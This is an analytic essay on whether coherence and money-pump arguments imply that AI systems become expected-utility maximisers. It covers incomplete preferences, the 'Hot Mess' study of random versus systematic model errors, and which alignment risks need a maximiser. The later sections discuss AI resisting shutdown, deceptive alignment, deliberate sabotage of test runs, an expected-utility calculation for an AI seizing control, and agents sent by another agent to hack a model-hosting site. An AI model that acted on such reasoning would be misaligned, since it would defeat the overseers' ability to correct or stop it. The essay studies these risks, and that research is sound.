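*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), also by Yudkowsky, gives the example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold one for 2 apples and another for 3, and no single exchange rate explains all three trades.

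The same essay describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more lives by moving the money. If moving money between options would not save more lives, his choices fit a consistent price per life, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. Robert may never think about that price. The essay states that its proof covers only his outward behaviour, so the price is an as-if description.

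Arbital also describes how someone who makes the Allais choices could lose money. A switch selects one of two gambles, a 10% chance of $1 million (A) or a 9% chance of $5 million (B). You prefer B and pay a cent to move the switch from A to B. A die roll then has a 90% chance of eliminating both prizes. If it doesn't, A becomes a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million. You now prefer A, so you pay another cent to switch back. But you lose both cents only if you choose afresh at each stage. If you had foreseen the second payment, you could have left the switch at A, or moved it to B and kept it there.

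Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, because it takes too much computation. An agent might give a theorem a probability of 0.3, then think of a useful lemma and give a probability of 0.5 to the theorem and the lemma both being true. He expects only that people won't be able to predict large violations in advance. He also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, the optimisation might miss some kind of incoherence, or the incoherence might do no harm. He advises against making a safe development method depend on the assumption of coherence.

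The fourth step is doubtful even if the third is right. If a bus is late one day in ten at random, I can't predict which days those will be, but I shouldn't plan as if it is always on time.

### What counts as a loss

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is trivial. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains the objection with a creature that twitches on the ground. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else. Such a function exists for any behaviour, so the fact that a system maximises expected utility doesn't imply that it will gather resources, resist shutdown or do anything else in particular.

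Money pumps have the same problem. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and back may simply have wanted to visit Paris, even though they end up where they started with less money. The taxi passenger has made a loss if they care only about where they are and how much money they have at the end of the day, but they may have wanted the rides if they care about the whole day.

We therefore need to decide which features of the world a utility function may depend on. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed this problem in 2019. If utility depends only on snapshots of the world, the traveller who enjoyed Paris seems irrational. If it can depend on entire histories, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. John Wentworth avoids the second problem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at one final time.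 Even then, an agent that is indifferent between all final states can do anything. To show that an agent has lost something, we also have to know something it wants, such as more money.

Yudkowsky has since replied that training makes systems care about outcomes. He argues that in almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes, strategies that go round in circles will score poorly, so a preference for circular histories won't survive. This is a reasonable prediction, but as another participant in the discussion pointed out, it adds a premise about how developers train AI. The theorems don't show that an intelligent system must care about outcomes.

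The same participant imagined a pretend stock market run in a class of teenagers who don't care about the fake money and only want the share prices to show funny numbers. Easy profits would remain because nobody would want them. Someone else answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded consistently. That would happen only if some players wanted money and the market took resources away from those who didn't. A network in training has no such rivals, and it comes under similar pressure only if wasting resources lowers its reward.

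### A pressure towards consistency

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but replies that incoherence may still make some behaviour less likely. An agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences as well as its behaviour. Suppose an assistant program signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. Some utility function fits this sequence, but if the program actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change.

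The pressure to become more coherent can come from the agent itself, from the people or selection processes that produce it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects most of the resulting changes to be small. Suppose an agent treats a red ball as equal in value to anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. A trader can sell it a red ball for fifteen blue ones and buy it back for ten, so the agent loses five blue balls. The agent is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. It will then waste less and pursue its existing aims more effectively.

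But the agent could also stop the losses by refusing to give more than ten blue balls for a red one or to accept fewer than fifteen when selling one. The trader could no longer exploit it, and it would never have to settle on a single exchange rate.

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that it hasn't made humans consistent about the Allais choices. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), she lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. It has to detect the inconsistency, judge the likely loss worth preventing, and be able to change its preferences. It also has to respond by changing them, rather than by concluding that the loss is fine because every trade was good. A deployed network with fixed weights can't retrain itself, so most of the pressure on it has to come from its developers.

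Ngo answered that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent maximiser. Shah's objection applies again if we define preferences by behaviour, and if we define them by what happens inside the system, we need an account of internal preferences. Grace's suggestion relies on which outcomes an agent tends to favour, which is again behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. People die if they suffer enough damage, but you couldn't design a working artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. Another commenter thought that theorems about health points could still help doctors decide whom to treat first, and Ngo agreed that this would be useful.

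Shah and Grace disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah accepted that coherence could turn weak goals into stronger ones, and said he was arguing against the claim that intelligence alone produces goals. Neither knew how large the effect of coherence was.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent that refuses to settle on a price for red balls has incomplete preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley uses such agents to attack the first step of the argument. He calls a strategy dominated if some alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A coherence theorem would prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems that people usually cite and found none that proves this.

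The representation theorems don't involve dominated strategies, and the Dutch book theorems constrain only probabilities. The complete class theorem does involve dominance, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. In the two-coin problem, this assumption is built into the losses, because giving every outcome a number ranks all the outcomes.

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to argue that rationality requires each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Thornley points out that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the whole case depends on the argument for completeness. Gustafsson's conclusion is also only about what rationality requires, which leaves open whether AI systems will satisfy the axioms.

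Ruth Chang suggested the following money pump for completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a kayak plus $10 to a kayak alone, but has a preferential gap between each of these and a parrot. If it starts with the kayak and $10, it may swap them for the parrot, then swap the parrot for a kayak alone. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it has lost $10.

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the kayak and the $10 will therefore keep the parrot. He argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can work backwards from the last one. Such an agent gives something up only if it can later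 reach an outcome that is no worse, and the rule allows it to choose that outcome.

Without advance knowledge, the agent might take the parrot, and someone might then force it to exchange the parrot for either a kayak alone or a kayak and a $5 fine. Both are worse than what it gave up, so the rule permits neither. Thornley would blame this loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

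Adam Bales and Sami Petersen have developed this criticism further. Bales argues that an agent that avoids exploitation need not maximise expected utility, and Petersen gives a formal choice rule that lets agents with incomplete preferences avoid dominated plans.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Thornley's post that if an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed the money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. When Thornley cited the rule, Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent whose behaviour was incoherent but not dominated. He said that a rock also avoids exploitation, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent with incomplete preferences can be as powerful as we like.

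Another commenter thought the agent in Thornley's example was barely different from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed about that example, but said agents with many gaps could behave quite differently. He also conceded that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to a maximiser. He was mainly arguing against the idea that a powerful agent that doesn't start out as a maximiser will probably become one.

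Yudkowsky's challenge is harder to answer if we add up choices across many copies of an agent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each makes one choice. Half choose a parrot over a kayak plus $10, and the other half choose a kayak alone over a parrot. No copy has broken Thornley's rule. Together they have 500 parrots and 500 kayaks, but if every copy had made the opposite choice, they would have had the same number of parrots and kayaks plus $5,000.

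An owner who cares about the total therefore has a reason to make the copies agree on how much a parrot is worth. Robert's case is similar. He might start with no view on how to weigh children's lives against old people's, but if he can't change his spending to save more of one group without saving fewer of the other, we can describe his choices with consistent relative values. These values apply only to the total he is trying to improve. If nobody compares this year's budget with next year's, the values can change between the two without anyone noticing a loss.

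### What trained networks supply

The argument applies to a trained network only if the network has preferences over outcomes, because without them nothing counts as a loss. Those preferences must also be stable across contexts, and training must penalise the losses that inconsistency causes. The table shows how far three kinds of system meet these conditions.

| System | Preferences over outcomes | Stable across contexts | Training penalises the losses |
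|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | Not required by its training | No, it imitates whoever wrote the text | No |
| Chat model | A broad ranking in its assistant role | Partly | Rarely |
| Long-running agent trained by reinforcement learning | Probably, for outcomes like those rewarded | Unclear outside familiar tasks | Yes, when waste lowers the reward |

If a story is about a man who takes taxis in circles, a text predictor lowers its loss by predicting that he will get into the next one. A commenter on DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) suggests that the predictor may still be coherent in a narrow sense, because its utility depends only on its next output. That kind of coherence implies nothing about its preferences over what happens in the world.

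Training a chat model on ratings of single replies makes it behave like a fairly consistent assistant, but a rater could approve of each step in the gym example without noticing the overall loss. The model also can't follow Thornley's rule across conversations without a record of the options it has turned down.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks fits the argument best. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two reasons to expect agents that behave like maximisers: competition may eliminate agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning scores actions with an explicit numerical reward. But he warns that an agent often doesn't adopt the training reward as its own goal, especially in conditions that differ from training. The reward may also allow wasted steps. An agent that gets full marks for finishing a 50-step job within 100 steps can spend another 30 going in circles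 without penalty.

DragonGod argues that learning is less likely to produce one fixed utility function than values that influence decisions in particular contexts, and cites humans and other animals as evidence. In the comments, one reader replied that an agent could gradually stop its values from interfering with each other without becoming a maximiser overall. Another pointed out that even an agent with changeable values could build a separate system that is a maximiser. Evidence that trained networks aren't maximisers therefore doesn't rule out their building one.

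### Random and systematic failures

If optimisation removes visible inconsistencies, one might expect the mistakes of better models to become less erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' failures are systematic or random. They usually had a model attempt each task at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

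Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions and software repairs.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because long answers to the same question were much less consistent than short ones and about equally accurate. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent often can't undo its actions and try again.

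Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The random share of those errors fell with model size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, and found that bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

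Their measure can't support that conclusion without further evidence. In the software tasks, each unit test counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. Improving on a single test therefore makes the remaining failures look more random. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, even if it deliberately sabotages the other 10% of runs.

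*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" by this measure, even though it hardly ever made mistakes. The critique adds that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that a small model's bias may reflect a lack of ability instead of a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. A member of the Hot Mess research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

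Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error will dominate as models become more capable. Their results are therefore compatible with a capable system that consistently pursues a badly chosen goal.

Random failures on long tasks show that training had not yet removed every visible loss from these 2025 models, but they don't show that models can't pursue a goal for long. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best systems could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours.

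### Which alignment arguments need a maximiser

Arguments about power-seeking don't require an agent to maximise expected utility, only to have some preferences about the future and be able to act on them. An agent that can't rank a kayak against a parrot may still prefer more money to less, and money helps it get either one. An agent also has a reason to resist shutdown if shutdown would prevent an outcome it wants.

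The goals don't even have to last beyond one task. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. We can see why the incident was dangerous without knowing whether those agents satisfied the independence axiom.

Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later, requires more stability. The hidden goal has to persist from training to deployment, and DragonGod argues that the system would have to be coherent enough to resist changes to that goal. A single lasting goal might be enough, even if the system had no settled preferences about anything else.

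Some predictions depend on the sizes of utilities as well as their order. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing control and will be shut down if it fails. If control has a utility of 1 and shutdown 0, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.1. An expected-utility maximiser will make the attempt if carrying on as normal has a utility of 0.05, but not if it has a utility of 0.2. The AI ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases. To predict what the AI will do, we would need to know its utilities, and it would have to apply them consistently to a gamble it had never faced.

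Arguments that a maximiser can't be made to accept correction or shutdown also depend on the full theory. One participant in the debate with Thornley suggested that, if this problem is unsolvable for utility maximisers, researchers should study agents that have incomplete preferences but can't be exploited. A developer who built such an agent would have to preserve the useful gaps in its preferences through later training, even when closing them would save money across many copies.
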